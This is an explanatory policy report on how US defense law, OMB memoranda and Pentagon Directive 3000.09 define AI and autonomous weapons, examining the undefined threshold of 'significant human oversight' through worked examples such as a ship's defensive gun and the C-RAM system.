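# Undefined thresholds in AI policy definitions: what counts as "significant human oversight" in military systems

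## The Pentagon's legal definition of AI and the threshold it leaves open

United States defense law has defined artificial intelligence (AI) since August 13, 2018, when President Donald Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Congress passes such an act every year to set policy and authorize spending for the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). Section 238(g) of the act defines AI in five alternative ways. Under the first, a system can count as AI because it works "without significant human oversight". The section has no measure of how much oversight is significant, so the officials who buy, test and approve military systems have to judge that.

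### The five parts of Section 238(g)

Section 238 stands as a note to a statute on military research, the U.S. Code's *Research and development projects* (2018). In plain words, its definition of AI covers:

1. A system that "performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that learns from experience and improves when it receives data.
2. A system, in software, hardware or some other form, that solves tasks calling for humanlike perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
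3. A system whose designers meant it to think or act like a human, for example a neural network or a cognitive architecture (a software model of how a mind is organized).
4. A set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task.
5. A system whose designers meant it to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

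A system needs to fit only one of the definition's five parts. Their odd mixture of styles has an academic origin. Researchers have never agreed on a single definition of AI, and *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, sorts their attempts in a table into four groups: systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. Three of the four appear almost word for word in the third and fifth parts of the statute.

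In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Mark Dalton says the drafters chose comprehensiveness over precision. Dalton, a former Navy cybersecurity engineer who now directs technology policy at the think tank R Street, sees some sense in that choice because a new technique will probably fall under at least one part of the definition. However, ordinary automation may fall under one too.

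### What Congress wanted it for

Section 238 is mostly about organization. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's work on AI and to name, within a year, a senior official with principal responsibility for it. The official's duties include developing a strategic plan, speeding up fielding, giving guidance on which AI information is secret, and helping with ethical and legal policies. Competition with China was much of the motive. Brandon Knapp, in *A new council could advance artificial intelligence for the military* (2018), connected an early draft to American officials' worry about a government-led Chinese push, and Dalton describes the same worry. Funding was also a factor, since a statutory category helps the department track its AI spending and ask for more money.

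The definition opens with the words "In this section", so it applies only to these tasks and does not bind other federal agencies. Dalton says that it has nevertheless served as a template for later federal definitions, and that this has worked poorly where a regulation needed a more exact one.

Congress also gave the Secretary one year, until August 13, 2019, to "delineate a definition" of AI for use within the department, under subsection (f). Together, the two subsections suggest that Congress meant its own five parts as a working description for one set of tasks and expected the Pentagon to write the definition it would actually follow.

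The Pentagon missed the deadline. As of March 2020 it still had no standard definition, according to the *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) by the Department of Defense Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. To explain the delay, staff at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had set up in June 2018 to lead its AI work, told the auditors that they had no authority to coordinate anyone else until the department named the center's director as the senior official in October 2019.

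The auditors asked five parts of the department how they defined AI and got five answers, none of which mentioned human oversight. An Army task force required a system that learns on its own. The Navy and the Air Force both defined AI as systems that perform tasks that normally need human intelligence. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, defined it as programs that solve problems without explicit programming. The Strategic Capabilities Office defined it as the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decisions, which would also describe the work of a staff officer.

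Colleagues disagreed about whether the same project was AI. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager told the auditors that a missile project was AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project's own manager said that it flew predefined formations and was autonomy, not AI. At the Office of Naval Research, a contractor called an unmanned vehicle project AI, while the office's AI lead called it an autonomy project that used AI to identify images.

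The RAND Corporation, a research organization that had studied the department's AI work at the center's request, thought AI was changing too fast for a standard definition to help the Pentagon identify its AI investments or judge what talent it needed. The Inspector General disagreed, arguing that the department could not account for AI projects or govern them without one. The auditors have the stronger argument on counting, because a count needs some rule about what to count, even if the rule is revised every year. But the reply from the department's chief information officer did not make clear what he would do about a definition, and the auditors listed that recommendation as unresolved.

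The senior official's role has since passed to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The glossary in that office's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), spells out the abbreviation "AI" but does not define the term. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) records that the Deputy Secretary placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025. It is unclear whether anyone has fully carried out the order in subsection (f). Dalton (2026) still treats the five parts of Section 238(g) as the text program staff must use to work out what the Pentagon regards as AI.

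### Where the oversight clause came from

The oversight clause originated in a civilian bill that predates the defense act. On December 12, 2017, Representative John Delaney and six colleagues introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* in the House, and a companion bill in the Senate contained the same clause. The sponsors wanted the Secretary of Commerce to set up an AI advisory committee, with 19 voting members, to study issues such as jobs, competitiveness, bias and privacy. Their definition of AI began with systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances, without significant human oversight".

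That definition, unlike the later one, used a sliding scale, under which the more humanlike a system was within the context of its tasks, the more it could be said to use AI. It also gave the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as an example of acting like a human, and it let the advisory committee revise the definition whenever the committee thought fit. Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator* welcomed the provision for revision, having warned that a good lawyer could argue that a Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy, fell under the oversight clause.

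The House Armed Services Committee released its draft of the defense act on April 25, 2018, and Knapp's article from that spring already quotes the clause. *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill*, the House Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities' text from early May, has all five parts in nearly final form. The drafters had dropped the sliding scale, the Turing test and the power to revise. They had also moved the language about humanlike perception and planning into its own part, and merged thinking like a human with acting like one.

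In that draft of the bill, the definition appeared in Section 1051, which ordered a review of advances in AI for military use. It was separate from Section 921, which would have created a council to oversee AI policy across the Pentagon. At this stage the definition's five parts defined the subject of a study, where vagueness does little harm.

The Senate's version of the act contained a section on "joint artificial intelligence research, development, and transition activities", according to the copy on the legislative site Bill Sponsor. Section 238 of the final law combines that title with the House subcommittee's five parts, almost unchanged. A conference committee reported the merged bill on July 25, 2018. The House approved it by 359 to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act*. The civilian bill, the House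 draft and the enacted section all leave "significant" and "oversight" undefined.

### Thresholds, with and without numbers

A threshold is the point at which a rule starts or stops applying. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a quantitative threshold, meaning one stated as a number, and a police officer can use a radar gun to check whether a driver has exceeded it. An instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed" also has a threshold, since some speeds are plainly unreasonable. But drivers and police have to judge for themselves where it lies, and they may disagree until a court decides.

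A rule can improve on "reasonable" without naming a speed. For example, it could require drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see is clear. The permitted speed would change with fog, rain and bends, but an examiner on a test track could still check whether a driver complies. This is an operational threshold, meaning one that people can check by observation or testing, whether or not it includes a number. The 30-mile limit is also operational because radar guns can measure speed, but a numerical limit that nobody knew how to measure would not be.

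"Significant human oversight" resembles the reasonable speed. Dalton complains that the definition lacks meaningful thresholds, and gives this phrase as the first example.

Rules often combine a precise threshold with a vague one. The Congressional Research Service reported that in 2019, Pentagon components had to coordinate with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on any planned AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. The cost threshold is easy to apply, but whether a project counted as an AI initiative depended on which office was asking, as the dispute over the missile shows.

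### Classification and adequacy

The managers of that missile project disagreed about whether a system falls under a definition, which is a classification question. Answering it does not answer the adequacy question, which is whether the human oversight of a system is good enough for its use. Oversight can be excellent in a system that clearly meets a definition of AI and dangerously poor in one that meets none. A city's decision on whether an electric scooter counts as a motor vehicle settles whether the rider needs a license plate, but not whether the rider is watching the road. In the same way, the laboratory could have settled on "AI" or "autonomy" for its missile and still not have known whether anyone could call the missile off in time.

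Classifying a system as AI has mostly administrative consequences. It determines which projects an office must report and which reviews apply. The Pentagon reportedly had more than 600 active AI projects in 2019, but FedScoop's *The DOD needs to define AI and protect its data better* (2020) concluded from the Inspector General's audit that the department did not know its true total. Congress has since required the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. An office that does not regard its system as AI has little reason to report it or submit it for review.

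Other rules address whether human oversight is adequate, chiefly Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". This question is easy to confuse with whether a system meets the legal definition of AI, because both involve human oversight.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers often describe oversight by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to choose or approve an action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

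Official terms for weapons match these phrases only roughly. The Congressional Research Service quotes three. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected, which is close to "in the loop", although the weapon may then proceed without the operator. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A human-supervised autonomous weapon, which has a human "on the loop", is designed to let operators halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it is still officially an autonomous weapon.

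Phrases like "on the loop" describe a person's position relative to the system but not the conditions they work under, so an operator is "on the loop" whether they have two seconds to react or two minutes.

### The officials who have to apply the words

Acquisition is the Pentagon's term for developing and buying equipment. Each program has a program manager, who is responsible for the system's cost, schedule and performance. A decision authority, usually a more senior official, approves the program's move from one stage to the next, for example from development to production. If the two interpret "significant" differently, the program manager may plan without some of the work that the decision authority later expects.

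Contracting officers have the legal power to sign and change contracts on the government's behalf, and a requirement becomes a company's obligation largely through its contract. In 2020, for example, an Inspector General audit reported security faults at components and contractors, including weak passwords and computers that did not lock when idle. It recommended that the contracting officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency plan how to verify the contractors' repairs. Anyone can check whether an idle computer locks, but a contracting officer would first need written criteria to check whether a contractor has provided for significant human oversight.

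## What the words "significant human oversight" decide in that definition

Few systems count as AI only because they lack "significant human oversight". Most software that engineers would call AI falls under some other part of Section 238(g), however closely people supervise it. The phrase matters mainly for older kinds of automation. For example, whether a gun that fires by fixed rules counts as AI can depend on what "significant" means.

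### The logic of the clause

A system is AI under Part 1 of the definition if it meets either of two tests. The oversight test covers systems that work in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", and the learning test covers systems that can learn from experience. Because the tests are joined by "or" ("that performs ... or that can learn"), a system that learns is AI under Part 1 however much human oversight it has.

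Parts 2 to 5 do not mention oversight at all. Let U mean that a system works in varying and unpredictable circumstances, O that it has significant human oversight, and L that it can learn. Let P2 to P5 mean that it fits the part with that number. The system is AI if this statement is true:

(U and not O) or L or P2 or P3 or P4 or P5

Changing O changes the result only when U is true and L and P2 to P5 are all false, meaning that the system faces unpredictable circumstances, does not learn, and fits none of the other four parts of the definition. Dalton observes that most contemporary AI systems qualify under several parts, and for those systems the phrase "significant human oversight" does not affect the result.

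Congress wrote that AI "includes" the five parts. Lawyers usually treat a list after "includes" as examples and a list after "means" as complete, so someone could argue that a system outside all five parts is still AI. That would make the oversight phrase matter even less. The verb "performs" also matters, because it makes the oversight test concern how a system carries out its tasks in practice, while the learning test concerns what the system can do. A crew might therefore change a weapon's classification by switching it to another mode. Courts have settled neither point, and according to Dalton there has been no significant judicial interpretation of the definition.

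### Three systems and five parts

One system to compare is a gun that defends a ship against missiles. Its radar measures the speed, heading and distance of each approaching object, and its computer fires at any object within limits that engineers wrote in advance. No part of the system learns. A second is an image classifier, a neural network that labels vehicles in drone video, where an analyst checks every label before anyone uses it. A third is a conventional aircraft autopilot, which holds course and altitude by fixed formulas while the pilots monitor it.

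| Test | Rule-based gun | Image classifier | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, oversight test | Depends on the crew | Probably not, since an analyst checks every output | Depends on the pilots, and on whether flying conditions are "unpredictable" |
| Part 1, learning test | No | Yes | No |
| Part 2, humanlike tasks | Only on a broad reading | Yes | Only on a broad reading |
| Part 3, thinking or acting like a human | No | Yes, as a neural network | No |
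| Part 4, techniques that approximate a cognitive task | Only on a broad reading | Yes, as machine learning | Only on a broad reading |
| Part 5, acting rationally | Only on a broad reading | Probably not | Only on a broad reading |
| Can the oversight phrase change the answer? | Yes, on a narrow reading of Parts 2, 4 and 5 | No | Yes, on the same narrow reading |

The classifier is AI whether or not the analyst does her job. If she went home, it would simply qualify on one more ground.

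Whether the gun and the autopilot count as AI under the other parts depends largely on how broadly one reads those parts. Shooting down a missile involves perception and physical action, so a generous reader could put the gun under Part 2. Dalton thinks that Part 4 could arguably include rule-based systems. On such readings, nearly all automation is AI, and oversight is irrelevant. A stricter reader would say that radar does not perceive as a human does, and that comparing a speed with a limit is arithmetic rather than cognition. The agents and robots that Part 5 gives as examples also use learning, which the gun does not. On this stricter reading, only the oversight test could make the gun AI.

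Engineers design an autopilot for a known range of conditions, outside which it hands control back to the pilots, but nobody can predict each gust of wind. If these circumstances count as predictable, the autopilot is not AI under the oversight test, even when nobody is watching it. If they count as unpredictable, two attentive pilots keep an airliner's autopilot out of the definition, while the same control software would be AI in an uncrewed aircraft that no one monitors.

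The oversight test could matter for real weapons such as the Israeli Harpy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Harpy as a drone that, from the early 1990s, could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars. A weapon of that age probably relied more on stored rules than on learning, so without the oversight test, a strict reader could conclude that the Harpy was not AI even though it could find and attack its own targets.

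### What would make oversight "significant"

"Significant" could describe how closely people watch the system, whether they can stop it, or whether they approve each act. These readings can lead to very different conclusions about the same gun.

Suppose the ship's gun fires three seconds after it detects a missile, and its operator needs five seconds to understand the display and press a halt button. She watches the display constantly. Her oversight is significant if the test is attention, but not if the test is the power to stop the gun, because it fires before she can act. Against slower missiles, the crew can make the gun wait 15 seconds, which gives her time to halt it, although she still does not approve each shot. In another mode, the gun cannot fire until she presses a button, but on a busy day she is also running two other consoles and presses the button at every alert without looking.

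Is the gun AI under the oversight test?

| Setting | If attention counts | If the power to stop counts | If approval of each shot counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires after 3 seconds, operator watching | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fires after 15 seconds, operator watching | No | No | Yes |
| Waits for approval, operator distracted | Yes | No | No |

Under each of the three readings, the answer is "yes" for at least one setting and "no" for another, and no setting has the same answer under all three. The gun's hardware and software are the same in every setting.

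Manufacturers and militaries already run the same weapon in different ways. Anduril, an American weapons company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". But Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on whether to attack. If significant oversight means approving each act, only the arrangement described in the interview provides it. Either way, the Altius would probably be AI under Section 238(g), because it can recognize and track targets by itself. For a drone like this, the operator's role has little effect on whether it is AI, but it does affect the drone's weapon category under Pentagon policy.

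The degree of human oversight can also change during a single flight. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives into a target), and gave up control only in the final dive. But the drone could keep pursuing a selected target even after losing its data link. Once the link is lost, an operator who approved the attack and paid close attention to it can no longer call it off.

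The power to stop probably fits the ordinary meaning of "oversight" best. Overseeing a system means more than watching it, and a person who must approve every act is closer to operating the system than to overseeing it. But nothing in Section 238 settles the matter, and a program manager could reasonably argue for another reading.

### More oversight, less AI

The oversight clause is a poor safeguard because the more human oversight a system has, the less likely it is to count as AI. Rules about human oversight usually require more of it.

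Without changing a rule-based gun's code, an office could argue either that the gun is AI or that it isn't. To keep the gun out of the reviews that apply to AI, the office could seat an operator in front of the display and argue that the gun no longer qualifies. If the office wanted AI funding instead, the easiest way to relabel the gun would be to describe the operator's role as minor. Dalton warns of such "AI washing", the practice of labeling conventional systems as AI for money or prestige.

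A demanding standard for "significant" also makes the definition broader. If oversight is significant only when a person approves every shot, guns that fire automatically under a watchful crew count as AI, but most of them don't if a glance at the screen is enough. Someone who wants more weapons to go through AI reviews should therefore want a demanding standard, even though the standard does not by itself improve supervision.

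The clause would not work as a safety rule. If a law required significant human oversight of every system covered by the oversight test, a gun without that oversight would break the law. Once a crew supplied the oversight, the gun would leave the category and the law would no longer apply to it, so no system could ever be both subject to the law and in compliance with it. Congress did not write such a law in Section 238, but a safety rule that borrowed the definition would need to state the duty of oversight separately and apply it to systems that the definition covers for some other reason.

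### How the Office of Management and Budget read the definition

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management for the president, has given the most detailed official interpretation of Section 238(g) in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. The interpretation applies to agencies' own use of AI.

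OMB had little choice of definition because the AI in Government Act of 2020, which ordered it to write the guidance, refers back to Section 238(g). OMB explained in its reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), that it wanted to match the act. One commenter had called the definition too narrow. Others wanted it to expressly include automated decision-making systems, but OMB refused because such systems do not always use AI. As a result, a definition that Congress had written for one section of a defense act came to apply to civilian agencies too.

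M-24-10 reproduced all five parts and added four points to guide their interpretation:

1. The definition covers machine learning and its subfields, including generative AI.
2. It does not cover systems whose behavior comes only from rules that humans defined, or that learn only by copying an observed practice exactly.
3. No system is too simple to count.
4. It covers systems with any degree of autonomy, including none, and systems that operate "both with and without human oversight".

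OMB's statement that systems with oversight also count as AI is consistent with the statute, although it seems to leave the words "without significant human oversight" with no purpose. OMB was describing the definition as a whole, and Parts 2 to 5 and the learning test apply regardless of oversight. The image classifier, for example, is AI whether or not an analyst is involved. OMB also could not have deleted the phrase, since a memorandum cannot amend a statute.

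The exclusion of rule-based systems has a larger effect on the phrase. Oversight can change whether a system counts as AI only if the system learns nothing and fits none of Parts 2 to 5, and nearly every such system runs on human-defined rules. OMB excluded those systems regardless of oversight, so on its reading neither the conventional autopilot nor the gun is AI. There may be exceptions, such as a controller whose settings were found by an automated search and then fixed, but they are rare, and many engineers would put them under Part 4 anyway. The oversight phrase is still in the text that OMB quoted, but it now affects the classification of almost no systems.

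Under this interpretation, OMB's exclusion seems to remove much of symbolic AI, the older tradition of building intelligent programs from explicit rules, but Dalton reads the statute as accommodating that tradition. An agency could also dispute whether a system's behavior comes "only" from human-defined rules, because one learned component is enough to bring the system back under the definition. If the gun used a neural network to tell missiles from birds, for example, its behavior would no longer come only from such rules.

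OMB collected information about human involvement separately from the definition. Its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies to list their uses of AI and, when unsure, to lean toward including a use. For uses that affected people's rights or safety, agencies then had to report whether the AI could make a consequential decision or take a consequential action "without direct human involvement". Classifying the system first and reporting on human involvement afterwards is more sensible than the order in Part 1.

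### What the 2025 memorandum kept

In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum dropped many of the earlier one's terms, including its definition of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But it kept Section 238(g) and all four interpretive points, including the one about oversight.

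M-25-21 separately requires oversight to be adequate. Where AI is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on such things as rights, health or safety, agencies must ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". OMB did not define "suitable", but its example shows that suitable oversight does not always require a person to approve each act. A safety mechanism may have to act at once to prevent harm, which would make it impracticable to wait for a person to approve its activation. The agency must still work out appropriate oversight and accountability for it.

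None of this binds the designers of the ship's gun, because both memoranda exclude AI that is a component of a national security system. That legal category includes information systems for commanding military forces and systems integral to a weapon. OMB explained in 2024 that President Joe Biden's executive order on AI had reserved those systems for a separate national security memorandum. M-25-21 refers agencies to other policies for them, including Directive 3000.09. But M-25-21 would normally cover the Pentagon's other software, such as a program that screens applicants for civilian jobs, although the department does not have to list its uses of AI individually.

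A weapons program can still cite OMB's interpretation as a sensible reading of the same words. Its decision authority is free to disagree.

### A definition with no oversight test

Federal law contains another definition of AI, in a chapter on the national AI initiative. Under U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022) (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)), AI "means" a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for human-defined objectives. According to a further sentence, which Saint Louis University reproduces in a library guide, such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive their environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

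This definition does not depend on human oversight. A system that only recommends a target to an officer can qualify just as one that attacks by itself can, because "recommendations" and "decisions" both count. The image classifier clearly qualifies. The gun makes decisions that influence a real environment, so it meets the opening words, but whether it is AI depends on whether a radar track is a "model" and whether comparing it with preset limits is "model inference". The autopilot raises the same difficulty. This definition is therefore also vague in places, but engineers can debate whether a system qualifies by examining the machine, and their answer will not depend on whether an operator is watching it.

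Federal policy has used both definitions for years. Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025, retained the "machine-based system" wording, as Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman note in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*. Ten weeks later OMB issued M-25-21, which cites that order but uses the definition from Section 238(g).

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued on June 5, 2026, adopts the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which has no oversight test. The memorandum replaced the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security roles. It uses the words "human oversight" once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI with little regard for such oversight.

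The closest thing to an oversight standard in NSPM-11 is "controllability", which the White House defines as being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". The agencies must assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be controllable, steerable, reliable and robust. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. A system could be reliable and robust without any human involvement.

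Controllability combines monitoring with the power to intervene, and it does not require anyone to approve each act. It also suits a safeguard, because better control helps a system comply instead of removing it from the category. But the definition sets no time limit for intervening. An operator who cannot halt the gun's first shot could still switch it off before the second, and a program manager might call that corrective action. Nor does the definition specify that a human must do the monitoring. Because the requirement is about design, a gun with an excellent halt button could satisfy it even if nobody were there to press the button.

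### Which definition governs what

No single definition of AI now covers everything the Pentagon does:

- For the tasks that Congress set in Section 238, such as coordinating the Pentagon's AI work, the five parts of Section 238(g) apply, with the oversight phrase. NSPM-11 cannot change them, because a president cannot amend a statute by memorandum.
- For agencies' use of AI outside national security systems, the same five parts apply, but with OMB's four points from M-25-21.
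- For duties under NSPM-11, the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) applies.
- For approving autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 has categories of its own, based on who selects and engages the targets.

NSPM-11 may bring the five parts back into national security work. The president gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of agencies that sets security policy for such systems, 90 days to issue a policy on AI in national security systems. The policy was to be as consistent as appropriate with rules like M-25-21. If the drafters copied M-25-21's definition along with its requirements, the policy would exclude rule-based systems, including the ship's gun, however little the crew watched it. If they used NSPM-11's definition, engineers would have to decide whether the gun's radar tracks are models.

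## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, applies whether or not a weapon counts as AI. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorts weapons by whether the operator or the machine selects the targets. A gun that follows fixed rules can therefore be an autonomous weapon, while a missile with a neural network in its seeker may not be.

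The directive separates the question of what category a weapon belongs to from the question of whether people have a large enough role in using it, while Section 238(g) combines them. A weapon's category determines which officials must approve it, but the standard for human involvement is the same for every category. Every design must let the people who command and operate the weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's three-page glossary does not define "appropriate".

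The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. In 2017 it updated only titles and references, according to the summary of changes in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The 2023 revision left the core of the policy unchanged, as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported the day the revision was released.

### Three categories of weapon

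The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon only has to decide which individual targets or "specific target groups" to attack. The weapon may find, track and rank targets, time the shot and home in. An autonomous weapon can select its own targets. It is also operator-supervised if its design lets operators halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive does not specify how much damage is unacceptable.

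These definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select its own targets, and semi-autonomous if its *intended* use is to attack only what an operator has selected. Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but waits for an operator's decision, arguably fits both. Whether such a weapon needs approval depends on its intended use, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers any weapon that has no mode "intended to function" autonomously.

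The phrase "specific target group" has a fairly useful definition, which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An operator who sends a drone after "those six tanks" has selected a target group, but one who sends it after "any tank of that model" has left the selection to the drone.

Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones would have to search for them one by one. The glossary has no rule for deciding whether the scattered tanks are still the group that the commander chose. If they are, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, but if they are not, it is selecting targets for itself.

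### Which weapons need senior review

Senior review adds two approvals to the ordinary acquisition process, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three officials must approve the weapon each time. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the development decision, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the fielding decision.

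To find out whether a weapon needs this review, a program manager has to work through several questions:

1. Does the directive cover it? Mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator steers by hand are outside the directive, as is any system that is not a weapon. For the meaning of "weapon system", the glossary refers readers to a separate military dictionary.
2. Does it have an intended autonomous mode? If not, it needs no senior review. The directive leaves open whose intention counts and what would prove it.
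3. Is it a supervised defensive weapon? Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they attack "materiel" (equipment, as opposed to people) in local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", roughly those that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers. They must be protecting an installation with people in it or a vehicle or vessel with people on board. A looser exemption covers the defense of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, with no condition about the kind of attack. "Local" and "time-critical" have no definition.
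4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? A beam that stalls an engine might qualify, and would be exempt.
5. Have the officials approved it before? A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. If a manufacturer updates a weapon's software every month, someone has to decide every month whether the difference is substantial.

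The directive calls for written records of any decision that a weapon is exempt from review, and a working group of officials from across the department advises the military services on request. But it is not obvious who makes the final decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to clarify which person or agency determines that a review is necessary.

A weapon that goes to senior review faces seven checks before development and seven more before fielding. The first check on each list concerns human judgment. Before development, officials verify that the design has the capabilities to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. Before fielding, they verify that the controls, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to allow those levels. This second check requires evidence, but the directive sets no threshold for passing.

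Some of the other checks are close to operational thresholds. For example, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Testers could set a limit of ten minutes and two square kilometers and check whether the weapon complies. The directive also makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it assigns nobody to set a minimum for human judgment.

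### A gun that protects a base

The counter-rocket, artillery and mortar gun, or C-RAM, is a land-based version of the Navy's Phalanx gun. Its radar tracks incoming rockets and shells, and the gun fires to destroy them before they reach a base. It works as a semi-autonomous weapon when a person has to approve each target, and as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon when it fires automatically and the crew can halt it.

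The gun needs the same approvals in either mode. The directive treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous, so a program office cannot avoid senior review by promising that the crew will approve every shot. Under the oversight test in Section 238(g), that promise might be enough to change the gun's classification. The gun is exempt from senior review because its automatic mode protects people from fast attacks, and it could lose that exemption if it were used for another purpose.

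| Use of the gun | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic mode, and a person approves each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fires automatically at rockets over a staffed base, and the crew can halt it in time | Operator-supervised | No |
| Fires automatically at rockets over a staffed base, but the crew cannot halt it in time | Autonomous, not operator-supervised | Yes |
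| Fires automatically at people near the fence, and the crew can halt it in time | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| Fires automatically at rockets over an unstaffed depot, and the crew can halt it in time | Operator-supervised | Yes, on a plain reading |

"In time" means before unacceptable damage, which is difficult to judge. Suppose the gun, like the ship's gun on its fastest setting, fires at an object before its operator can press the halt button. If the object is a rocket, this does no harm. If it is a friendly helicopter, the crew may be dead before the operator can act. Whether the gun is operator-supervised therefore depends on how often it would make such a mistake, which testers can estimate, and how often the department is willing to accept one, which somebody has to decide.

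Once the gun is in the field, commanders need specific approval to use or modify it in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

### Why the Pentagon left "appropriate" open

C-RAM also shows why a single number would be a bad idea. Suppose the radar picks up a rocket 12 seconds before impact. A rule that gave operators at least 15 seconds to consider each target would leave the base undefended. But 15 seconds would be far too little time for the operator of a drone over a town, who may have to work out whether a truck is carrying soldiers or a family.

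American diplomats have used this kind of argument at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2016, according to Just Security, the US mission described the wording as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. In an August 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the United States called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and rejected any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". It said the right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare, settings and functions of the same weapon. With C-RAM, for instance, an officer should decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, but nobody needs to decide how far ahead of the rocket to aim.

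People can also exercise judgment well before anyone fires. Engineers decide what sort of radar track the gun may shoot at. Planners choose the sector of sky it covers and route friendly aircraft around it, and a commander decides whether the threat justifies automatic fire. The Congressional Research Service describes the standard as broad human involvement in "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", rather than manual control. Decisions that people make calmly in advance may well be better than those of a frightened operator with four seconds left. Another US paper from 2018 argued that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Where that is true, adding a human step could lead to more deaths.

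These are good arguments against one number for all weapons, but much weaker ones against stating, for each weapon, what its operators and commanders must be able to judge, and when. The officials who conduct a senior review already have to decide whether a particular weapon allows enough human judgment. The directive does not require them to record what they counted as enough in terms a tester could check, but they could do so, and keep the record secret if publishing it would help an enemy.

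### How weapons can avoid the review

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has argued that the semi-autonomous label lets highly autonomous weapons avoid senior review. The directive's glossary gives him some support, because it counts certain "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target only after launch.

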